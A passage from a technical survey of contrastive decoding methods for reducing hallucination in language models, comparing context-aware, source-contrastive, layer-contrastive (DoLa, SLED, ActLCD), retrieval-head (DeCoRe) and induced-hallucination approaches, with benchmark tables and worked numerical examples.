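| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
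| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 → 77.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

FactKB and ROUGE-L scores rose for all eight models on both sets of news articles. The paper's headline 14.3% gain in factuality for LLaMA is a relative increase, equal to 11 points. The gains on NQ-Swap were larger, but LLaMA still gave the document's answer only 38% of the time with the contrast. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family tested, already used the document well and gained much less. It also got worse on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data.

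In tests of OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with model size. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so benefit more.

The question-answering results are stronger evidence for the comparison than the summaries are. Both methods answered questions with greedy decoding, which involves no chance, but generated summaries by nucleus sampling at 0.9. Without the article, the next name in a summary could be almost anything, so the reference distribution is nearly flat. Dividing by it changes almost nothing, which leaves roughly p_main raised to the power 1 + alpha. At alpha = 0.5, this is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. Less random sampling reduces unsupported names by itself, as Lee and colleagues found with greedy decoding, and Shi and colleagues did not report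 a greedy baseline for summaries. Some of the gain in FactKB may therefore come from less random sampling rather than from removing the article.

### A replication on summaries that answer a query

In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) independently repeated the news experiments with eight models of 3 to 11 billion parameters and added two data sets in which the summary has to answer a query. One comes from Debatepedia, an encyclopedia of debates, and the other, PubMedQA, comes from biomedical research. The table gives averages over the eight models.

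| Data set | FactKB, ordinary | FactKB, alpha = 0.5 | ROUGE-L, ordinary | ROUGE-L, alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 85.2 | 87.7 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| XSum | 50.1 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 19.4 |
| Debatepedia | 32.7 | 38.7 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| PubMedQA | 89.1 | 93.3 | 24.0 | 23.1 |

The gain in faithfulness replicated, but it was smaller than in the original and varied between models. With alpha set to 0.3, the value Xu used for the main results, FactKB scores improved for all eight models on XSum, seven on Debatepedia, six on CNN/Daily Mail and five on PubMedQA. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the better models, did not improve on either query-focused set.

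On these two sets, a stronger contrast raised FactKB and lowered ROUGE. The change was sharpest for the larger FLAN-T5 model on Debatepedia, where FactKB rose from 33.9 to 43.0 and ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5. Xu suspects that the reference summaries there are worded very differently from the documents, so a summary that stays closer to its document matches them less well. The summaries may also have become less fluent or answered the query less well. Xu did not measure fluency directly, and ROUGE cannot distinguish between these explanations.

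Xu also sampled at a temperature of 1, so the replication does not show how much of the gain comes from reduced randomness. The second prediction nearly doubled the time per token, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

### Removing the source in translation

Translation models sometimes produce fluent or repetitive text that has little to do with the source sentence. These models are never trained without a source, so Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, make the comparison using a different sentence, picked at random from the same document. If a translation is about as probable for the wrong sentence as for the right one, it is probably a hallucination.

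Their method, source-contrastive decoding, subtracts probabilities where context-aware decoding subtracts logarithms. It scores each token as

`score(w) = log(p_main(w) - lambda × p_reference(w))`

with lambda at 0.7. This keeps absurd tokens out without a plausibility constraint. With the numbers from the mayor example, the difference inside the logarithm is 0.43 for "Lindqvist", 0.02 for "Okafor" and 0.001 for "teapot". A token can never end up with more than its original probability, however rare it is in the reference distribution.

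Sennrich and colleagues tested two multilingual models on 57 language pairs, most with little training data. They counted a translation as defective if it shared almost no character sequences with the reference translation. The share of defective translations fell from 7.3% to 2.4% for one model, M2M-100, and from 5.6% to 2.5% for the other. The share stuck in repetition fell from 9.3% to 2.0% for M2M-100 and from 5.9% to 2.0% for the other model. The choice of random sentence hardly affected average scores, which were nearly identical across three runs.

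The contrast also had drawbacks. M2M-100 mistakenly wrote in English more often (375 times instead of 260, out of 57,684), since contrasting with a random source sentence does not penalize output in the wrong language. Adding a second reference distribution, produced by instructing the model to write in the wrong language, cut this to 88. Quality fell slightly for translation between English, French and German, where the models had produced no defective translations without the contrast.

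In *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024) kept the correct source sentence but weakened the model's access to it. A translation model's encoder reads the source, and its decoder writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. For the reference distribution, they either disconnected the encoder or scaled the decoder's attention to it down to 1%. They measured quality with COMET, a trained model that scores translations.

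On sentences where the smaller of two M2M models had hallucinated, the average COMET score rose by 14.6 points, from 47.4 to 62.0. For the larger model, the gain was 11.0 points. Some improvement would be expected from almost any method, because these sentences were selected for their bad translations. But one comparison suggests that removing the source matters. When Waldendorf and colleagues used the smaller M2M model with full access to the source as the reference for the larger one, the same formula brought no gain on these sentences (54.2, against 54.4 without any contrast).

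On all other sentences, the smaller model's score fell from 77.4 to 74.3. Because the contrast adds 14.6 points on hallucinated sentences and loses 3.1 on the rest, it raises average quality only if the model hallucinates on more than about 18% of sentences. Hallucinations are usually much rarer, so Waldendorf and colleagues suggest using the contrast only after a detector has flagged a translation. Source-contrastive decoding showed no such loss when they scored its output the same way, although the two experiments differed in other respects.

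The contrast cannot supply a translation the model is unable to produce. In French-to-Swahili translation, detected hallucinations fell from 514 to 171. In English-to-Pashto translation, which the smaller model does badly, they fell only from 1,465 to 1,111. Repaired sentences often still contained ordinary translation errors.

### Removing only part of the input

Context-aware decoding requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is the evidence. Huang and Chen (2025), in *Delta*, avoid this by masking a random 70% of the tokens in the whole prompt, including the question. In their example, the prompt describes a moldy banana and asks for its colour. With "moldy" masked, the model is likely to predict "yellow", the usual colour of bananas. Subtracting this prediction from the one for the full prompt favours "brown".

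If only part of the evidence is removed, the reference distribution still reflects the rest. At a masking rate of 70%, a decisive word like "moldy" has a 30% chance of remaining. If it remains, both predictions favour "brown" and contrasting them changes little. Masking may also remove words that identify the subject of the question, and in that case the contrast no longer isolates the effect of the evidence.

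Huang and Chen tested Delta on Llama 3.1 8B with alpha set to 0.3 and the usual plausibility constraint. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference output.

| Questions | Greedy | Greedy with Delta | Sampling | Sampling with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| SQuAD 2, answer in the text | 59.1 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| SQuAD 2, no answer in the text | 23.6 | 38.2 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
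| TriviaQA | 48.3 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.9 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 11.8 |

Delta's largest gain is on questions that the text does not answer, where the model should say so. Under greedy decoding, this gain came with a small loss on questions that the text does answer. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Delta helped only when the model sampled, and even then it scored below plain greedy decoding, which also takes less compute. On two tests without any supporting text, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points. Huang and Chen did not compare Delta with removing the whole passage, so it is unclear whether partial removal has any advantage beyond convenience.

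### When the model already knows what the source says

If a token is just as probable without the source, the source did not make it more likely but may still support it, because the model may have already learned the fact in training.

Suppose a new article correctly reports that Okafor has succeeded Lindqvist as mayor. With the article, the model gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.60 and "Lindqvist" 0.30. Without it, "Lindqvist" has only 0.10, while "Okafor" still has 0.60 because the model learned of the appointment in training. The article has tripled the probability of "Lindqvist" merely by mentioning him. At alpha = 1, the formula gives "Okafor" a weight of 0.60 and "Lindqvist" 0.90, so the decoder wrongly picks "Lindqvist". Ordinary decoding would have picked "Okafor", which the model ranks first with or without the article. At alpha = 0.5, "Okafor" would stay narrowly ahead.

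Tao and Agrawal (2026) found a real case of this kind in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. They asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Their own method mostly chooses between the two predictions, and it contrasted them for only 1% to 2% of tokens.

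Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, trace part of the problem to changing two parts of the prompt at once. A typical prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, so removing the passage means rewriting that instruction too, and the contrast mixes the two effects. They separated the effects by replacing either the passage with an unrelated one or the instruction with its opposite ("Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage").

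Changing the passage typically affected the model's answers 22 times as much as changing the instruction, measured in log probability. But the effect of the instruction depended more on whether the passage contradicted what the model remembered. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, the effect of the instruction fell by 59% and that of the passage by 31%. The instruction matters less in these cases because a model told to ignore the passage will give the same answer from memory. A decoder can therefore contrast strongly with the opposite instruction and do little damage where the passage and the model's memory agree.

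Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, uses both reference distributions:

`score(w) = log p_main(w) + 1.0 × [log p_main(w) - log p_opposite(w)] + 0.5 × [log p_main(w) - log p_unrelated(w)]`

Lee, Park and Lim compared it with single contrasts on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the table, a conflicting passage contradicts the fact the model has learned, and the passage gives the right answer.

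| Decoding | Conflicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Unrelated passage only | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Opposite instruction only | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The second row shows the effect of lowering the temperature, a check that the summarization experiments lacked. This gained only 0.2 points, so reduced randomness explains almost none of the benefit for short answers. Context-aware decoding gained the most on conflicting passages, but on ordinary ones it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had got right, compared with 3.7% for the factorized version. The factorized version also had the best score on ConFiQA, 7.1 points above sampling. Lee, Park and Lim had not used that data set to choose the method's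 settings.

These results are better supported than most in this area because they come from three runs per model and include tests of each part of the method. But they cover only short answers in English, and the method works only when the prompt keeps the instruction separate from the passage. Generation takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling because the model processes three prompts at every step.

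## The view that the model should be compared with a weaker version of itself

When a question comes without a source document to remove, researchers have instead weakened the model and used the weaker version's prediction as the reference distribution. They reason that a weak model makes many of the same mistakes as a strong one, but more often, so a token that the strong model favours much more than the weak one is more likely to reflect something the strong model has learned.

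### A large model and a small one

The 2022 method that gave contrastive decoding its name pairs a large "expert" with a small "amateur" from the same family, for example OPT models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Li and colleagues were not trying to reduce hallucination. They wanted a model to continue news, Wikipedia and story passages without repeating itself, as it does under greedy decoding, or drifting off topic, as it does under sampling. Small models do both more than large ones, so subtracting the amateur's prediction should penalize both faults. The objective is

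`score(text) = log p_expert(text) - log p_amateur(text)`

Beam search looks for the continuation with the highest score, using only tokens that pass the plausibility constraint. The amateur receives only the last token of the prompt, which weakens it further. In the sentence about Barack Obama, the expert put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favoured it.

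Human judges preferred the contrastive text to text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Li and colleagues expected the contrast to bring out facts that only the expert model had learned, but they measured the text's quality, not its accuracy.

The amateur has to make the same kinds of errors as the expert. Text quality was best with the largest expert and the smallest amateur, but dropped when the amateur was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it and makes different kinds of errors. On summarization, where even small models write well, using a small amateur gave lower ROUGE scores than using none.

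### The contrast as a guess about a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a mathematical explanation of why subtracting a small model's prediction helps. They write the score as

`score(w) = expert logit(w) - (1/T) × amateur logit(w)`

where T is the amateur's temperature. Suppose a token has a logit of 2 in the small model and 5 in the large one. If the trend continues, a still larger model would give it more than 5. The theorem assumes that T is above 1 and that each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The score is then (1 - 1/T) times the logit of a hypothetical model whose size is

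`hypothetical size = (expert size^T / amateur size)^(1/(T-1))`

To prove this, draw a line through the two known logits and extend it past the expert by 1/(T-1) times the distance between the two models. The logit at that point is

`expert logit + (expert logit - amateur logit) / (T-1)`

Multiplying this by (1 - 1/T) gives the expert's logit minus 1/T times the amateur's, which is the score.

At T = 2, the line extends past the expert by the full distance between the two models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is about 99 times as large as one with 70 million, so the hypothetical model would be about 99 times as large again, with about 680 billion. The token with logits of 2 and 5 would have a logit of 8 in the hypothetical model, and its score is half that, 4. Halving every logit makes sampling more random but doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

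The contrast formula does the same without the halving, and its contrast strength alpha equals 1/(T-1). An alpha of 1 therefore corresponds to the 680-billion-parameter model, and an alpha of 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 69 billion parameters.

The theorem also explains why the two models should come from the same family. If the amateur were trained on different text from the expert, the contrast would exaggerate that difference too. Chang and colleagues give the example of an amateur that is more likely than the expert to mention Biden rather than Trump. The contrast would then favour "Trump", even in a sentence about who was president after the 2020 election.

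The theorem does not cover the original experiments, because Li and colleagues set T to 1 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2. At T = 1, the score is the difference between the two logits, so it ranks tokens by how much they gain from the small model to the large one, regardless of their probability under the large model.

If the straight-line assumption held for models far larger than the expert, the contrast would make a 6.9-billion-parameter model perform like one a hundred times its size. Chang and colleagues' results are much more modest. They tested Pythia on questions whose correct answer was already among the model's top 20 tokens, and they chose the best T for each data set.

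| Questions | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 6.9B with contrast | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| ARC (science) | 69.2 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| SocialIQA | 66.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 |

The contrast did roughly as well as a model nearly twice as large on two of these sets and clearly worse on ARC. A setting that reproduced a 680-billion-parameter model should have done far better.

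The results on FactualityPrompts also depend on the model family. For Pythia, contrasting and sampling with p = 0.6 gave fewer unsupported names than ordinary sampling with p = 0.8 (40.9% against 43.3%) and more varied text. For OPT, the contrast at p = 0.6 gave slightly more unsupported names than ordinary sampling from the top 20 tokens (36.0% against 34.3%), but also more varied text. Chang and colleagues take the smaller benefit as a sign that OPT's logits follow a straight line less closely.

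### Obvious blindness

Extrapolation can go wrong when the small model already ranks the right answer first. In Chang and colleagues' example, the clues in a simple question point to bees. Both models rank "bees" first, but the expert also treats "invertebrates" as a candidate, while the amateur gives this rare word a very low logit. The logit for "invertebrates" therefore rises much more from amateur to expert than the logit for "bees" does, and the contrast ranks "invertebrates" first, although it is a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly.

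Suppose the amateur gives "bees" a logit of 8 and "invertebrates" 3, while the expert gives them 9 and 7. At T = 2, the hypothetical model's logits are 10 for "bees" and 11 for "invertebrates", so it ranks "invertebrates" first. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because the expert gives "invertebrates" about 14% of the probability of "bees", above the usual cut-off of 10%.

Chang and colleagues call this failure obvious blindness. Comparing only two models doesn't show that the gain for "invertebrates" levels off, so their method, asymptotic probability decoding, also uses models of intermediate size.

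### Comparing the final layer with an earlier one

Many model families have no member small enough to serve as the amateur. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an earlier stage of the same model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (LLaMA 33B has 60). Each layer updates the hidden state it receives, and an output matrix turns the last layer's hidden state into logits.

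DoLa first applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at each of those layers. This works without extra training because each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the format changes only gradually.

The method then compares each early prediction with the final one and picks the layer that differs most. It measures the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m, this is

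`JSD(p, q) = ½ × sum of p(w) log(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ × sum of q(w) log(q(w)/m(w))`

where the sums run over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that have no token in common. The choice is made afresh for each token, but only among the even-numbered layers in one part of the network. Chuang and colleagues chose that part using validation questions. For LLaMA 33B it was the top third of the layers on TruthfulQA and the bottom third on reasoning tasks.

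Finally, DoLa subtracts the early log probabilities from the final ones and discards tokens that fail the plausibility constraint. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes more probable in later layers. In a hypothetical case where "Seattle" stays at 0.50 and "Olympia" rises from 0.04 to 0.40, the ratios of final to early probability are 1 and 10, so "Olympia" gets 91% of the probability split between the two words.

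DoLa scores each token by the difference between two log probabilities, with no setting for contrast strength. This ranks tokens as the contrast formula would with an extremely high alpha. Once a token passes the cut-off, only its proportional increase in probability counts, so a token that rises from 0.001 to 0.06 scores higher than one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

### More truth, or more answers?

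Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on open-ended questions from TruthfulQA. In the table, the percentage before each arrow is for ordinary decoding and the percentage after it is for DoLa. The last column is the share of answers that were "I have no comment".

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
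| LLaMA 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points for every model. Huang cites LLaMA 33B, whose truthfulness fell because it answered more questions. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under ordinary decoding. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the benchmark scored as false.

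For LLaMA 33B, the share of answers that were informative but false rose from 37% to 43%. The share of informative answers that were true also rose, from 46% to 53%. But answering more questions at the old accuracy would alone have produced about three fifths of the gain in the combined score. Whether this counts as less hallucination depends on whether users prefer a wrong answer to no answer.

The two smaller models are better evidence for DoLa because they rarely declined to answer even without it, and their share of true answers still rose by 10 to 12 points.

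Using LLaMA 7B as an amateur for LLaMA 33B raised refusals to 62.7%. Truthfulness reached 81.5%, while informativeness fell to 45.0%. The prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible response, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the contrast amplified the larger model's better ability to follow instructions. The contrast also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 33.8% to 28.4%, while DoLa raised it to 35.5%.

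In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model cannot decline to answer. DoLa raised the share of probability that LLaMA 33B gave to true answers from 49.5% to 62.3%, but the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first fell slightly, from 31.7% to 30.5%. That second share rose by less than a point for the 13B and 65B models, and only LLaMA 7B made a clear gain, from 25.6% to 32.2%. In the larger models, DoLa thus moved a lot of probability towards true answers without often changing which answer ranked first.

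### Why growth across layers should indicate truth

Chuang and colleagues base DoLa on earlier studies which found that lower layers mostly encode features such as parts of speech, while higher layers encode more of the meaning, and on work that changed facts in a model by editing particular layers. They also examined LLaMA 7B's predictions at each layer as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, whereas those for words like "was", or for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers.

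This suggests that late layers are largely responsible for recalling names and dates, but they can recall the wrong name. If the later layers raise the probability of the superstition about broken mirrors, DoLa favours it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct misinformation acquired in training. DoLa also gives little boost to a correct answer that the middle layers already predict, because its probability has little room to grow. This is the same obvious blindness that occurs when a large model is compared with a smaller one.

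Google's SLED (self logits evolution decoding) relies less on how much a token's probability grows from earlier layers to the final one. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) explains the method with a problem about buying six toys at 10 each, with 10% off for buying four or more. After "6 x 10", the final layer gives "=" a higher probability than "x", because sums in the training data usually continue that way. Many of the middle layers give "x" the higher probability, which leads to "x 0.9" and the right total of 54. Because the wrong token's probability has grown and the right one's has shrunk, DoLa's subtraction would reinforce the error.

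SLED reads out a prediction from every layer and combines them in a weighted average, p_layers. It then moves the final logits towards this average. In simplified form, the step is

`new logit(w) = final logit(w) + rate × (p_layers(w) - p_final(w))`

Suppose the final layer gives "=" a probability of 0.6 and "x" 0.3, while the average gives "=" 0.3 and "x" 0.6. At a rate of 2, the logit of "=" falls by 0.6 and that of "x" rises by 0.6, so "x" now ranks first. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), SLED's main settings are the rate and the number of top tokens it considers. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% over ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult data sets.

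Other methods keep DoLa's assumption about growth but follow the trend further. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, object that layer contrasts often treat the final layer as the most reliable. They extrapolate the probabilities of important tokens past the last layer, and choose the lower layer by its entropy instead of its distance from the final one. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and use it to adjust the prediction. DeLTa improved results on TruthfulQA by up to 4.9%. (It is unrelated to Delta, which masks part of the prompt.) Both methods apply the logic of Chang and colleagues' theorem to depth, so they would also go wrong when the trend is towards a wrong answer.

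Trivia questions test more directly whether growth indicates truth, because the model has to recall each answer from memory. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran DoLa on Llama 3 8B with no supporting text. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 56.6% without DoLa and 56.5% or 56.6% with it, depending on which half of the layers they used. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, accuracy was 26.6% without DoLa and 26.5% or 26.6% with it. If the contrast brought out stored facts in general, it should have helped on these questions. DoLa's gains on TruthfulQA may have more to do with how a model handles misleading questions and when it chooses to answer.

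Model size may matter too, though in the other direction. Chuang and colleagues found no gain in factuality from contrasting the layers of a small GPT-2 model, and suggest that only large models store distinct knowledge in different layers. They also found that picking the early layer at random gave worse results than not contrasting at all.

### Learning when to contrast layers

DoLa contrasts layers at every token, even where the model only has to repeat part of the question. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this harms longer answers. On a problem about toys for a dog shelter, DoLa's answer miscounted the toys needed at the start, and the rest of the calculation built on that mistake.

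ActLCD trains a small network to decide at each token whether to contrast layers or decode greedily, leaving the language model unchanged. To create the training data, GPT-4o compared a model's answers with the correct ones and marked the hallucinated passages. Tokens inside those passages count as ones where the network should contrast. The network first learns to imitate these labels, and then reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize a reward over the whole answer. The network gains 1 point for contrasting at a marked token and 2 for leaving an unmarked one alone, and loses 1 for an unnecessary contrast and 5 for a missed one.

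Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 | 46.8 | 41.3 | 52.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.3 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 68.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4 | 66.2 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 60.5 |

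SLED had almost no effect on most of these models, although its developers report gains. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings on GSM8K. The method is sensitive to those settings, and raising the rate from 2 to 3 cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 57% to about 37%. With the chosen settings, SLED improved four of the five models on GSM8K, but by less than a point each. DoLa lowered the scores of four models by up to 4.2 points, while ActLCD raised all five by 0.5 to 7.2 points.

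They also asked nine models to recommend software packages and counted the recommendations that did not exist. This test is useful because each recommendation can be checked against a package registry. Across Python and JavaScript, DoLa increased the rate of invented packages in 10 of 18 combinations of model and language, while ActLCD lowered it in 17. For Llama on JavaScript, the rate was 11.1% with greedy decoding, 17.4% with DoLa and 8.6% with ActLCD.

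A simple rule did not work as a substitute for the trained network. Zhang and colleagues tried contrasting only when the model's confidence was above a threshold. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, four of the five models did worse than with greedy decoding at every threshold. This was a strange condition to choose, though, because the plausibility constraint leaves few alternatives when the model is confident.

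These results support the view that contrasting at every token does harm, but they don't settle whether growth across layers indicates truth. GPT-4o's labels mark where an answer went wrong, which is not necessarily where a contrast would have corrected it. ActLCD also had the benefit of labelled answers to the kinds of questions used in the tests, including questions from TruthfulQA, while DoLa and SLED use no such labels.

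### Disabling the parts that copy from the source

A small model or an early layer is worse than the full model at almost everything, so the contrast amplifies many differences at once. DeCoRe, by Gema and colleagues, weakens only the model's ability to copy details from the prompt. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, components that pass information from one token's position to another. Some of them, called retrieval heads, do this copying. To find them, Gema and colleagues hid a piece of information in a long text and measured how often each head helped copy it into the answer. They then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero.

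The model with these heads disabled still receives the document but is worse at using it. Its prediction is the reference distribution, and DeCoRe applies the usual contrast formula. The contrast strength is the entropy of the main prediction:

`alpha = -sum of p_main(w) log p_main(w)`

In the mayor example, alpha would be 0.88. When the model is nearly certain of a token, alpha is close to zero and the contrast has little effect. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MemoTrap, the test with altered sayings, was 65.9% with greedy decoding, 69.5% with a fixed alpha and 74.1% with alpha set by entropy.

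The next table compares DeCoRe with greedy decoding and with context-aware decoding, which needs a document to remove from the prompt. The XSum row gives FactKB scores for summaries, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 8B, greedy | 8B, DeCoRe | 8B, context-aware | 70B, greedy | 70B, DeCoRe | 70B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 47.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 61.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
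| Natural Questions with a document | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| TriviaQA, no document | 56.6 | 56.4 | – | 74.8 | 74.8 | – |
| PopQA, no document | 26.6 | 26.9 | – | 40.6 | 40.6 | – |

DeCoRe made the models more faithful to a document but had almost no effect on what they could recall without one, as one would expect if the contrast isolates copying. On NQ-Swap, where the document contradicts the model's memory, removing the document worked better than disabling the heads, perhaps because the weakened model can still partly use the document.

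Shi and colleagues compared context-aware decoding only with ordinary sampling, which left open whether its gains came just from reduced randomness. For the summaries here, the baseline is greedy decoding, which has no randomness to reduce. Context-aware decoding still raised the FactKB score by 19.6 points for the 8B model and 4.3 for the 70B model, so reduced randomness cannot explain the whole gain in faithfulness, at least by this measure.

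Gema and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B as an amateur for the 70B model. This lowered the FactKB score on XSum from 61.3 to 54.7 and accuracy on NQ-Swap from 76.1% to 68.4%. The 8B model already copies from documents fairly well, so subtracting its prediction penalizes many words that the document supports.

On TruthfulQA, the same contrast with the 8B model raised the 70B model's share of answers that were both true and informative from 66.5% to 76.4%. DeCoRe raised the share from 44.6% to 53.0% for the 8B model but lowered it from 66.5% to 49.1% for the 70B model. Almost all of the difference came from informativeness, which rose by 10 points for the 8B model and fell by 18 for the 70B model. Truthfulness changed by less than two points for both.

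## The view that the reference should be learned

Contrasting a model with a smaller one amplifies differences in fluency and instruction following as well as in knowledge. Ideally, the reference model would write as well as the main one and differ only in getting more facts wrong. The logit gap between them would then be close to zero for ordinary words and large only for words that affect factual accuracy. Weakening a model by hand doesn't achieve this, so some researchers train the reference to make the errors they want to remove.

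### Training a copy to get facts wrong

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, proposed induce-then-contrast decoding, which has three steps. First, ChatGPT rewrites true text as fluent but false text. For example, it changes the location of a conference from Bangkok to Singapore. Second, a copy of the model trains on the false versions. This uses LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the copy should keep most of its other abilities. Third, the decoder subtracts the copy's prediction:

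`score(w) = c × log p_main(w) - log p_copy(w)`

The usual plausibility constraint applies. For c above 1, this ranks tokens in the same order as the contrast formula with alpha = 1/(c - 1), so c = 2 corresponds to an alpha of 1.

One of their examples is the question of how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose won the league's Most Valuable Player award (the answer is once). Suppose the main model gives "Two" a probability of 0.50 and "One" 0.40, while the copy, which is wrong more often, gives them 0.70 and 0.14. With alpha set to 1, "One" gets 76% of the probability split between the two words.

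For TruthfulQA, the copy was trained on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated texts. The two data sets had no ten-word sequence in common. For FActScore, the copy was trained on 3,500 falsified biographies. In the table, MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the best true answer above every false one, and MC2 is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers. The last column is the share of biography requests that the model answered.

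| Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | FActScore | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, greedy | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 37.5% |
| DoLa | 33.0 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 40.7% |
| Contrast with itself under a misleading prompt | 37.9 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Contrast with the base version | 41.8 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Contrast with a 1.3B model trained on falsehoods | 43.0 | 65.6 | – | – |
| Contrast with a 7B model trained on falsehoods | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 36.1% |
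| Llama 2 70B Chat, greedy | 37.7 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 50.5% |

The 7B copy raised MC1 by 8.7 points and MC2 by 14.5, which put the small model well ahead of one ten times its size. Inducing hallucinations only by prompting the model to fabricate information barely changed MC1. The contrast also raised Mistral 7B Instruct from 39.1 to 58.5 on MC1, about the same as GPT-4, and raised the 70B model to 51.0 with the 7B copy as its reference. The second prediction made generation take about 1.6 times as long. The gain on FActScore was only 2.5 points.

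### What the false examples contribute

The main model in these tests was the chat version of Llama 2, but the copy trained on false examples started from the base version, so the two models also differ in chat training. Contrasting the chat model with the unaltered base version raised MC1 by 4.2 points and MC2 by 5.8. These increases are nearly half of the MC1 gain and two fifths of the MC2 gain obtained with the trained copy, and they require no false examples.

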